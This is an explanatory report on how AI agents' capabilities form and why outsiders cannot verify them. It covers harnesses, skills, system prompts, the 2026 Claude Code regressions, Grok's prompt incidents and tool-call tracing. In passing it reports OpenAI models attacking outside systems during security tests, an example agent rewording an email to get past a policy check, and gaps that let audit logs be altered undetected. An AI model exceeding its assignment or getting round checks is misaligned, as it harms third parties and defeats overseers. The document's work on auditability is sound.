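# Records of how AI agents become capable, and why outsiders cannot yet verify them

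## What makes an agent capable, and what a record of it would contain

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a task, chooses an action such as searching the web or editing a file, reads the result, and chooses again until the job ends or something stops it. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and look for security holes. What an agent can do depends on the trained model and on the software and text around it, including instructions, tools, stored procedures and notes from earlier work. Different people change these parts at different times, so an agent that fails at a job in spring may succeed in summer under the same product name. An agent's capability formation is the sequence of changes that made it capable. Regulators, courts and other outsiders sometimes need to know that sequence, but the companies whose systems they are judging usually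 hold whatever records exist.

### The parts, seen through one task

Suppose a security firm runs an agent that tests web shops. A client has put a copy of its shop on an isolated machine and wants to know whether a logged-in customer can read another customer's orders.

The question goes to a language model. Training has set the model's weights, the numbers inside it, which stay fixed while it works and provide its general knowledge of how web shops are built. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, requested "high" effort in every system they compared, but warned that the label might not mean the same amount of thinking in each. Before the client's question, the model also reads a system prompt, the standing instructions in which the firm restricts the agent to the test machine.

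A model can only produce text, so it needs tools to do anything else. When it writes a structured request to run a command (a tool call), the software around the model, called the harness, runs the command and adds the output to the model's input. The harness also controls many small details, such as how much of the conversation to keep, when to ask a person for permission, and what to do when a command hangs. These details can cause a task to fail. Li and colleagues found 34 runs under one harness that were stuck on a final command that never returned, because that harness set no default time limit on commands. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight functions, including planning, permissions, retries and sandboxing (limits on what the agent's code can reach). It also counts tools, memory and standing instructions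 as part of the harness, but listing them separately is more convenient for keeping a history because different people change them.

The agent may also load a skill, which is a stored procedure for a kind of job, often a folder with a SKILL.md file. *SoK*, a survey of skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes skills from tools, plans and memories. A tool is a single operation with a fixed interface, a plan is used for one task and then discarded, and a memory stores what happened. A skill stores how to act, including when to start and stop. In the web-shop case, the skill might include instructions to open two customer accounts and try to access the orders of one while logged in to the other. Memory might hold a note from last month that this client's machine drops idle connections. The last component is the environment, meaning the test machine, with its processing power and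 time limit.

### Why the capability belongs to the whole

Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Service Access to Capability Theft*, give a definition that fits this picture. Take an agent *A*, made up of a model, a harness, tools and an environment, and give it a collection of skills *K*. Its capability on a family of tasks *D* is

$$C_D(A,K) = \mathbb{E}\,[V_x(\tau)]$$

where *x* is a task drawn from the family, τ is one run at that task, and *V* is 1 if the run solves it and 0 if it doesn't. In words, capability is the expected success rate. It has to be a rate because the same agent can pass a task today and fail it tomorrow. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* works out, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed three times running only about 42% of the time. The formula has no term for what the model can do alone. Prompt, memory and reasoning effort are missing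 from it too, but one can add them without changing the idea.

The clearest evidence that capability is a joint property of a model and the system it runs in comes from experiments that varied only the computing resources. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for one Claude model in one harness on one set of command-line tasks. The agent scored 6 percentage points higher with the most generous resources than with the strictest limits. Some of the gain came from fewer crashes, but with enough memory the agent could also take approaches that tight limits ruled out, such as installing many statistics packages before writing any code of its own.

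Swapping the harness can have a larger effect. Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 63 hard command-line tasks. In a harness called OpenHands, Claude solved 36 and GPT solved 31. In another, called PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Each figure rests on one scored run per task, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be luck, but its nineteen-task deficit in PI is much harder to attribute to luck.

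Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, are more sceptical about harnesses in general. They ran seven models through three harnesses on coding tasks and also reran systems with nothing changed, which most earlier comparisons had not done. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning an unchanged system. Only a few pairings of model and harness showed differences beyond this rerun variation. With one model, the harness OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points, which coincided with replies being cut off at the length limit, since OpenCode does not continue them. With another model, it led a rival harness by 14 points. *Beyond the Model* (2026) adds that the advantage of an elaborate harness generally shrinks as models improve. A harness's contribution therefore depends on how well it suits the model, which makes it hard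 to give each part of an agent a fixed share of the credit.

Skills also depend on the agent using them. Lyu and colleagues gave the same skills to a strong agent and a weak one, and the strong one passed 80.44% of tasks while the weak one passed 30.64%, so having the same files did not give the weak agent the same ability. Skills can still help a weak model a lot. In *Phronix*, Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) took two cheap models that solved 29% and 27% of a set of programming tasks and let the harness build its own store of skills and tools. The models then solved 91% and 87% with their weights unchanged, though some of that rise came from Phronix researching failed tasks and trying them again. But not every skill helps, and Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark on which curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 points, while skills that agents generated for themselves lowered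 them by 1.3 points.

Dangerous behaviour also varies with the setup around the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into outside systems during internal security tests. The company then built a test to measure the models' tendency to attack systems outside their assignment. Gertler and colleagues relay OpenAI's preliminary finding that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold under the production harness and system prompt, compared with the research setup. The figure is OpenAI's own, comes from one test, and combines the effects of the harness and the system prompt.

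### An agent in March and in June

A list of parts and their versions can record an agent's configuration on a given date. In the security firm example, with invented details, the agent fails all ten attempts at the web-shop task on 3 March. On 9 June it succeeds in eight out of ten.

| Part | 3 March | 9 June |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | model 5.1 | model 5.2 |
| Reasoning effort | high | high |
| System prompt | version 14 | version 14 |
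| Harness | release 2.8 | release 3.1 |
| Tools | shell, file editor | shell, file editor, browser |
| Skills | none for this job | order-access check, version 3 |
| Memory | one note on this client | one note on this client |
| Environment | test machine, two-hour limit | test machine, two-hour limit |

Four parts have changed. The firm also kept a trace (the recorded steps of the run) for every attempt, and the traces establish quite a lot about what the agent did. In March it spent most of its time in the shell and twice hung on a command. In June it loaded the skill, opened the shop in the browser, made two customer accounts and, while logged in to one, read the other's order. It never left the test machine during the June run.

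Now ask where the skill came from. Did the firm write it to give the agent this ability, or did the agent write it as a by-product of some other job? Did anyone approve it? On what date could the agent first do this, and which clients was it working for by then? No quantity of traces from March and June will answer those questions, however detailed they are. They need a history of the changes. (Which of the four changes made the difference is yet another matter, and takes experiments: four changes allow sixteen combinations, and the firm has run two.)

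### Three records

People often confuse three kinds of record. An action log lists what the agent did. An inventory lists the agent's components at a given moment, and each column of the table above is an inventory. A record of formation shows how the agent came to have those components by listing every change in order, with its circumstances.

Comparing the March and June inventories shows four changes. The two inventories still don't make a record of formation, because they omit the order of events and versions 1 and 2 of the skill, which had reached version 3 by June. Li and Hu (2026), in *SkillHone*, make the same criticism of the version diff, the standard listing of which lines changed in a file. A diff shows how the files changed, but omits the problem that the change was meant to fix, the evidence for it, and the alternatives that somebody tried and rejected.

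Logs and inventories have gaps even for the narrower job of explaining a security incident. In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rated how well common kinds of record answer six questions, such as where a risk entered, whether it persisted and why the agent took the dangerous step. Software inventories partly answered where the risk entered and didn't help with the other five. Plain logs partly answered three of the six. The ratings are the researchers' own, and they gave their proposed replacement the top rating on all six. Their design links the inventory to the log, so that an investigator can trace, say, a poisoned note from the session where it entered memory to the session where it did harm. This recovers part of the formation history, although the investigator still starts from a suspicious action and works outwards.

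Sometimes even the log is lost. Devarajan and colleagues had an agent add performance tracing to a genomics program, and it succeeded after 50 tool calls. Forty-nine of the calls were shell commands, and their output existed only in a transcript that was lost when the session ended. The agent had found that the tracer needed one extra build setting. A user could have told the harness to save that finding, but only if they knew which of the 50 calls mattered.

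### The minimum fields

A usable record of how an agent became capable needs at least six things for each change: the part that changed, its old and new versions, who changed it, when, why, and the evidence that the change worked. A record for the security firm's agent might look like this.

| Part | Old and new version | Author | Time | Reason | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
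| Harness | 2.8 to 3.1 | harness vendor; firm's engineer installed it | 2 April | hung commands now time out | vendor's own tests, unpublished |
| Weights | 5.1 to 5.2 | model provider | 21 April | none given | provider's benchmark scores |
| Tools | browser added | firm's engineer | 6 May | some shops need a browser | one trial run |
| Skill | version 2 to 3 | the agent, on a job for another client; no human review | 19 May | version 2 tried only one account | 7 of 10 practice shops, against 3 of 10 before |

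The two rows that depend on companies other than the firm have the poorest entries. The agent itself wrote the skill, so the author field has to allow for software as well as people. Ten practice shops is very little evidence given how much reruns vary, but a reader of the record could see that.

Published proposals each include some of the six. For changes during a run, Gertler and colleagues ask for the old and new values, who or what requested the change, its authorization, how long it was in effect, and any reversal. They do not ask for a reason or for evidence of benefit. Each entry in Li and Hu's system contains a diagnosis, a proposed revision, the evaluation evidence and the outcome, even when the revision is rejected, but not the author. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), every skill file lists its version, its parent version, the pool of traces it came from and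 its evaluation status. *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs* (2025) has the most thorough evidence requirements. Its design links each decision to adopt a skill to tool outputs, test results and the version of the checking program, so that a third party can replay the check.

A busy engineer will skip the fields for the reason and the evidence, and nobody can recover that information from the files later. Li and Hu estimated how much it helps developers. When they removed the decision history from their system, the skills it produced scored 13.4 points lower on one research benchmark and 10.9 lower on another. That version also had only a single score to guide it, so the missing history may not account for the whole loss.

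### Accountability, and who is asking

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it means that somebody can determine whether a system complied with the rules and assign responsibility if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for that. Auditing is reconstructing what happened from the evidence. A firm can hire excellent auditors and still not be accountable if its system leaves them no usable evidence.

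On this account, an auditor asks what happened, in what context, whether one can decide if it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. The answer on compliance can be yes, no or "undecidable", and a single missing field can make it undecidable. Suppose the security firm has a rule that no skill written by an agent goes into service without human approval. If the firm keeps only traces of runs, with no field for a skill's author or approver, nobody can establish whether it broke its own rule in May, however many traces it keeps.

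The people asking are third parties, who neither built nor operate the system and do not depend on its owner for their verdict. They want different things from the record. A regulator would want to know which part of the system the ability depends on. If it came with the new weights, other customers of the same model provider may well have it too. If it depends on the skill file, withdrawing the file might remove it, and copies of the file might spread it to other systems. Outside evaluators need to know whether the system in use is still the one they tested. Liu and Han cite a figure of more than two releases a day for popular harnesses, so it may well have changed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) asks for much less, only that anyone whose scores will be read as a ranking of models should disclose the harness.

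Customers want to know what they are buying and what might change after they buy it. Gertler and colleagues expect large buyers and the operators of benchmark leaderboards to be the most likely to force disclosure, by making it a condition. A court considers a specific harm after it has occurred, so it needs to know which versions were running at the time, who deployed them, and what inputs they had received by then. Researchers would like to compare many such histories to learn which kinds of change tend to produce new abilities.

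### Where the work has gone

Most existing research is about action logs, and records of formation are much less developed. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing agents and organizes them all around a graph of a single run. Its entry rules favoured work on the steps of a run, so the corpus could hardly have shown anything else. Those rules are still revealing, because the survey's subject is provenance, the study of where things came from. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examines 435 works to see what agents carry over from one session to the next. By its own coding, researchers have put more effort into accumulating and retrieving such material than into governing or undoing it. Products seem no further along. Gertler and colleagues found no dedicated record of configuration changes during a run described in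 the public documentation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, though diffs, session logs and permission events would let someone reconstruct part of one.

The exceptions tend to cover either the model or the rest of the agent. Of the eleven earlier works that Nian and colleagues compare, one keeps a protected log of events in a model's life, such as fine-tuning and deployment, but not of an agent's tool calls or use of skills. *AgentEvolver* (2026) describes versioned changes to tools, skills, workflows, memory and four other kinds of component, but holds the underlying model fixed. Both the model and the rest of the web-shop agent changed within seven weeks, so its history would need entries from the model provider, the harness vendor and the firm in a single sequence.

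## Prompts and settings that change without a lasting trace

The quickest way to change an agent is to change the text its model reads. This requires no retraining, and an edited line can reach every user the same day and be removed just as quickly. In 2025 and 2026, such edits, along with changes to settings and to the code that handles the text, made a popular coding agent worse for weeks and led a chatbot to praise Hitler. Users noticed the behaviour both times but had nowhere to look up what had changed.

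### How the input is assembled

A model remembers nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to supply everything again each time. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose harness runs on the user's own computer. Suppose a user asks it to add a diagram to a project's README file. The input for the first call contains these items, in this order:

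1. a system message, which OpenAI's server controls
2. tool definitions, meaning the name, description and accepted parameters of everything the model can call
3. standing instructions, which come with Codex and differ from model to model, unless the user substitutes a file of their own
4. a note on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission
5. any further instructions from the user's settings and other files
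6. the current folder and command shell
7. the user's request

The model might respond with a request to open the README. The harness opens the file and appends its contents to the list, as it does with any other file the agent retrieves. It also appends the model's reasoning from the first call, encrypted so that only OpenAI can read it. The harness then sends the whole list again, and may repeat this hundreds of times before the job is finished. If the user replies, the harness keeps the earlier exchange and adds the new message at the end.

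A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so agents trim long conversations. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex has OpenAI's server replace the history with a shorter, partly encrypted list. *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* (2026), which analyzes source code that Anthropic released by mistake, reports that Claude Code trims in five stages. Anthropic confirmed the leak to Fortune (2026). Each request also includes settings such as reasoning effort.

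### What remains after the call

| Part of the input | Who determines it | What usually remains |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's system message | model provider | whatever the provider keeps |
| Standing instructions | harness vendor, sometimes the user | the text in each release |
| Tool definitions | harness vendor, provider, outside tool servers | the vendor's own definitions; an outside server can change its list mid-conversation |
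| Permission and folder notes | harness, from templates | the templates |
| Requests, tool calls and results | user and agent | session files on the user's machine |
| Reasoning | model | often nothing the user can read |
| Trimmed history | harness and provider | a shortened version, sometimes encrypted |
| Effort setting | vendor's default or user's choice | a line in the user's settings, if the user chose it |

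The complete input exists only during the call unless someone saves it, and users can save most of it. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, a page of the Claude Code manual, describes an option, off by default, that stores the full request and response for every call. In *Tracing Claude Code's LLM Traffic*, Sung captured the requests by pointing Claude Code at a server he had modified to print whatever arrived. With Codex, even a perfect copy of the request would differ from what the model read. OpenAI's server adds its own message and decrypts the earlier reasoning after the request arrives, so only the provider could store the exact input.

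### Claude Code in spring 2026

Users began complaining in early March 2026 that Claude Code had become worse. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model itself.

One change was to the default effort setting. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6's thinking sometimes took so long that the screen seemed frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic made medium effort the default. Its tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog box, and most users stayed on medium. After more complaints, it reversed the decision on 7 April.

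On 26 March, Anthropic made a second change that went wrong. Claude's input normally includes its earlier reasoning, so that it can see why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper and faster. A bug made the harness clear it at every later turn as well, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug was not caught in human or automated code review, several kinds of test, or use by staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. It called sessions left idle for over an hour a corner case, but the software developer Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted eleven of them open on his machine and estimated that he spent more time prompting in these than in new ones.

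The third change was one line in the system prompt, which Anthropic added on 16 April with the release of Opus 4.7. It limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the line internally for several weeks and found no problem. While investigating the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt and measured the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. It did not name the evaluation or give the number of runs, and it takes many runs to tell a drop that small from chance.

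Staff couldn't reproduce the complaints, partly because many staff were using a different build from the public. Each change also affected different users on different dates, so the combined effect looked like a vague, general decline, and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the reports from the usual variation in feedback. An internal experiment with message queuing made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how Claude Code displayed thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested public builds.

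*What we can all learn from the Claude Code source*, published on 1 April, found that the leaked prompt for Anthropic's own employees already contained the 25-word and 100-word limits, which Anthropic's account leaves out. The employees' version also told Claude to run tests before reporting work complete, and it required a second agent to try to break any substantial piece of work. Those safeguards could have hidden the damage from the length limits during internal testing, although Anthropic has not offered this explanation. Medina, in *Claude Code Leaked Source Code Analysis*, puts the saving from the limits at about 1.2% of output tokens, which is small compared with a 3% drop in quality.

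### An outside analysis of the session files

Before Anthropic published its account, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a long statistical complaint on GitHub. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked her to the user account that posted it. The full text is also available in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), where benvanik describes the logs as his own and notes that Claude wrote the analysis. The complaint covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April.

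The analysis found a large change in how Claude worked. Claude read 6.6 files per edit up to 12 February, but 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and users interrupted it more than six times as often. Some of the evidence is weaker. A script for catching Claude when it tried to stop early fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before, but the script was a response to the bad behaviour, so the earlier zero means little.

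The analysis blamed a reduction in Claude's thinking, which it said began in February. It noted that the complaints came as Anthropic was hiding Claude's thinking from users, which made any reduction harder to see. The hiding spread from 1.5% of thinking blocks on 5 March to all of them by 12 March. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that Claude was still thinking and that the hiding only removed the thinking from the display and the stored transcripts. He also gave the dates of two changes that might have mattered. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code switched to "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to think. The move to medium effort followed on 3 March, by his account.

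Setting the weekly figures beside the dates that Anthropic later supplied gives this:

| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Known changes |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | medium effort; hiding of thinking begins |
| 9 March | 2.2 | all thinking hidden |
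| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | reasoning bug |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

Most of the fall came before any of the three changes in Anthropic's account. The data end less than a week after the reasoning bug began and two weeks before the length limit. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) says that the reported symptoms "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes, but this overstates how well the dates match. The new model and adaptive thinking fit the February fall better. The analysis gives some support for this. It estimated the length of hidden thinking from the length of an attached signature (a correlation of 0.97). By this estimate, thinking had shrunk by about two thirds by late February, before Anthropic hid any of it.

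Anthropic's account does not list adaptive thinking as a cause. But in another exchange, bcherny told a user that, according to company telemetry, all of the user's requests were sent at high effort, and that the turns in which Claude invented facts contained no reasoning. He suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning.

Without the change history, the session files were not enough to separate these causes, or even to rule out the users' own habits, because the team had gone from running one to three sessions at a time in February to ten or more in March.

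### Grok's system prompt

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people in public on X, so outsiders can see its failures as they happen. In February 2025 it briefly censored some sources, which xAI attributed to an unauthorized change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. On 14 May, people who asked Grok about baseball salaries or business software got remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The remarks stopped within hours. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that someone then deleted many of them, and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

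xAI's eventual statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints, said that an unauthorized modification to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made it had got round the company's review process. The statement gave neither the wording nor a name. xAI promised to stop employees changing the prompt without review, to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and to publish its system prompts on GitHub from then on.

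Less than two months later Grok was praising Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a code update on the night of 7 July had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. xAI noticed the replies the next morning and ran ablations to find the lines responsible. One read "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another "Reply to the post just like a human". KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as saying the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Musk also blamed the model. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes him complaining that he had spent hours on the system prompt but "too much garbage" was coming in from the foundation model. The two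 explanations are compatible, but nobody outside xAI could test how much each contributed.

The published prompts did not help here, though they should have. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison reports that the line about political correctness had never appeared in the published history. xAI was updating the repository by hand, so the public copy could differ from the prompt in use. The files are also mostly templates (the xAI page on GitHub lists their language as Jinja, a format for text with slots that software fills in later), so even an up-to-date copy would not show everything the model received.

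Publishing prompts did work for a smaller problem the following week. Grok 4 had been searching for Musk's opinions when people asked for its own. xAI announced that it had changed the prompt, and Willison (2025), in *xAI*, linked to the edit, which added a line telling Grok to do its own analysis and not rely on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Anyone could read the new wording and see when xAI had posted it, but they still had to trust xAI that Grok was running on this prompt.

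### What each remedy would have revealed

**Published prompts.** The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that only two of the eight companies it examined, Anthropic and xAI, published system prompts for their leading models. Anthropic's covered its website and mobile apps but not its API, the interface for other companies' software, and left out the tool descriptions. OpenAI published nothing for ChatGPT, though Codex's standing instructions are in a public repository. A published Claude Code prompt would have shown the length limit the day it was added, but not the effort default or the reasoning bug, since neither was prompt text. InfoQ reports that after Anthropic said it had removed the limit, a Reddit user claimed the instructions to be brief were still there. A published prompt could have settled the dispute. The phrase the user quoted, "short and concise",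 is not the line Anthropic removed, so the user and Anthropic may both have been right. Publishing Grok's prompts would have revealed the May and July changes only if software had automatically posted whatever was running.

**Version control** means keeping every version of a file, with the author and time of each edit. Anthropic and xAI must have had something like it, because both could date their changes afterwards. Outsiders got Anthropic's dates weeks later, and an open history would have given them to Laurenzo while she was still guessing. It would have helped less with the reasoning bug, because reviewers had already read that edit and seen nothing wrong with it. But a saved edit can be worth rereading later. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code and its surroundings, the model found the bug, which Opus 4.6 had missed.

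A company could store a hash of the input and show it to users without showing them the prompt. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice any edit to the text changes the code. A single hash for the whole input would not reveal edits, because the input grows with every call and that changes the code anyway. With a separate hash for each item, users would have seen the hashes for old reasoning keep dropping out of the list after 26 March, and a new hash for the standing instructions on 16 April. They would have seen the effort change only if Anthropic had hashed the settings too. In July, anyone could have compared the hash of Grok's running prompt with the hash of the published one and seen that they differed, provided that xAI's systems reported the running prompt's hash honestly.

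Claude Code users already had a crude version of this check for the reasoning bug. Providers reuse earlier computation when an input begins with exactly the same text as the previous one, and clearing old reasoning breaks the match. Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Claude Code's optional telemetry counts the tokens reused in each call, so a careful user could have seen that number fall in resumed sessions and concluded that something was altering the input.

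A company can release a change gradually and record it in a change log. If only a tenth of users get the change at first, the company can compare them with everyone else during the same week. This would probably have been the best way to catch the reasoning bug, as long as Anthropic looked at stale sessions separately. Anthropic has now promised gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude less capable, and a broad set of evaluations for every edit to the system prompt. For outsiders, a gradual rollout is worse than a sudden one unless the log records who got which version and when, because two users on the same day may have different agents without knowing it. Announcing a change in a dialog box does not replace the log. One user who replied to Cherny had not known about the move to medium effort until output quality "nosedived", and lost perhaps a day's work.

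### Why operators do not keep everything

Full prompts often go unsaved partly because they take up so much space. Every request repeats the whole conversation so far, so the total text sent grows with the square of the number of calls. If an agent makes 100 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens, the final input is 200,000 tokens long, but the 100 inputs total about 10 million. Saving each new item once, with a list of the items in each call, would take roughly a fiftieth of the space.

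Privacy is a more serious objection, because the inputs contain customers' code and conversations. Some of OpenAI's customers have contracts under which it retains none of their data, and Bolin explains that Codex resends the full history partly for their sake. Claude Code's telemetry omits the text of users' prompts by default. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company explaining that when it investigated an earlier set of faults in 2025, its privacy rules kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. But a record of changes needs much less than the full inputs. In all of these cases the company changed its own instructions, settings or code, and it could log those changes without including anything a customer wrote.

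The remaining explanation is secrecy. Companies worry about distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* describes several defences against this in the leaked code, including one that hides the details of tool calls. System prompts also take work to write, and rivals can copy a published one in seconds. Even so, Anthropic and xAI both published the exact prompt lines at fault when they had to explain a public failure.

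## Tool-call histories scattered among many record keepers

A company has a complete record of an edit to its own system prompt, but a single tool call can pass through the systems of four organizations within seconds. Each may log the part it handled, so an investigator who wants a record of the whole call has to piece it together from logs that nobody designed to be combined.

### One call, step by step

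Suppose the security firm's agent has to check whether the web shop's software has any published flaws. The firm allows it one tool that reaches beyond the test machine, a search service run by a data company. The company passes the agent's queries on to a public database of such flaws.

| Step | Who can log it | What the log can hold | What breaks the link to the next log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the request | model provider | full input, reasoning, tool name, arguments, an identifier for the call | the firm may get the reasoning encrypted, or not at all |
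| Harness checks and sends it | security firm | tool name, arguments, approval, time | retries and approvals are often missing; the identifier may go no further |
| Tool server handles it | data company | the firm's account, the query, time, errors | no conversation; one account may serve many agents |
| Database answers | database operator | the data company's address, the query, time | nothing that identifies the firm or its agent |
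| Result returns | firm, then model provider | the result, perhaps shortened | a shortened copy no longer matches the data company's |

If the harness doesn't pass the call's identifier to the data company, the investigator has to match the firm's log with the data company's by time and query wording. That works for an unusual query sent when there is little traffic, but not when fifty agents ask about the same software in the same minute. It also fails when the harness retries after a timeout and the data company records three entries for a call that appears once in the firm's log.

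The harness usually keeps the fullest log, but even that can lack important details. Nian and colleagues point out that an entry for a database query may omit both the query and the data it returned, so an auditor knows that something happened but not what. They also found that agent tools rarely record retries, fallbacks and approvals as separate steps. In their example, an agent drafts an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the sent email, nobody can tell whether it was an ordinary message or one that the agent reworded to get past the rule.

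Fixing this at the harness adds little delay. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs. It records the arguments, the output, the time and whether it allowed the call, blocked it or waited for a person. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

Tool calls are harder to trace when a main agent hands part of a job to a sub-agent, as often happens, because the sub-agent has its own conversation. Its log may show a call that fetched sensitive data, but not which agent asked for the data or why the sub-agent picked that skill. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) treats traceability as a property of the whole chain. Suppose a person gives a task to agent 1, work passes down a chain to agent 5, and the record of the handover from agent 2 to agent 3 is missing. An auditor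 then can't trace the output of agents 3, 4 or 5 back to the person, even if all the later records are good. Nor can anyone check agent 3 by giving the same model the same input, because that input was in the missing record. This rule is a little too strict, since an investigator might find a copy of the message elsewhere, but it explains why one participant's careless record-keeping can make other participants' records less useful.

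Each organization also decides how long to keep its log, and the periods vary widely. OpenAI keeps nothing for some customers, while in August 2026 Anthropic could still read the transcript of a test run from January.

### Traces and spans

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, offers a way to join these logs. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one timed operation, with a start, an end, an identifier and the identifier of the span that caused it (its parent). All the spans with the same trace identifier make up a trace, which is a more specific meaning than the recorded steps of a run. The flaw search could produce this one:

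| Span | Parent | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| agent run | none | harness |
| first model call | agent run | harness |
| search tool | agent run | harness |
| request to the tool server | search tool | harness |
| handling of the request | request to the tool server | tool server |
| second model call | agent run | harness |

Software can draw the tree from the parent column and show where the time went. The tutorial *OpenTelemetry GenAI* describes an agent that is sometimes slow. Ordinary logs contain the model call but nothing about the tool, but the tree shows that one tool server hangs just after it starts.

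The fifth span joins the tree only if the harness sends the trace identifier with the query and the data company's server records it. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models, notes that MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tool servers) now has conventions for this. The public database has no span here because its operator does not take part in the tracing.

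The field names in OpenTelemetry's conventions are still changing. According to a release list by the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.38 added details of tool calls, 1.39 added MCP and 1.41 added a field for reasoning tokens. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still has the status "Development". Honeycomb, a monitoring company, explains how to rename fields that don't match the conventions, and notes that Claude Code already sets many of the standard ones, including the conversation's identifier, the model and the tool's name. According to TrueFoundry, recording the content of messages is optional, and without it a trace may show that a search took two seconds but not what the agent searched for.

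Zhou looked at 10,796 OpenTelemetry traces from AI-Q, a research assistant made by NVIDIA. They came from a public dataset in which researchers had attacked the assistant in 22 ways. Zhou found three gaps:

- **Integrity.** Spans refer to each other by identifier and nothing more, so anyone who can write to the storage can change, delete or reorder them without leaving a sign.
- **Identity.** A span contains the name of a function, but no proof of which agent called it.
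- **Privacy.** The traces held the full text of inputs and outputs, readable by anyone with access.

The large number of traces adds less evidence than it seems to. The first two gaps come from the format, so ten traces would have revealed them as well as ten thousand. The privacy gap depends on a setting, and turning content off closes it but removes the evidence an investigator most wants. Zhou's own design stores a hash of each message in the shared log and leaves the message itself with the parties, who can produce it later for checking only if they have kept it.

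### Finding a skill's use in the logs

How much a log shows about skills depends on which harness wrote it. Gao (2026), in *Evidence-Calibrated Runtime Reconstruction for Agent Skills Across Heterogeneous Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents the same tasks, each with a skill to use. Gao planted faults in most runs, such as a missing file or a failed command, and tried to reconstruct from the logs whether the agent had used the skill and where it went wrong.

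| Agent | Runs in which the logs showed skill use | Failure events in 24 runs with a planted failure | Failure events in 6 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0 of 42 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenCode | 42 of 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Qoder | 42 of 42 | 24 | 6 |

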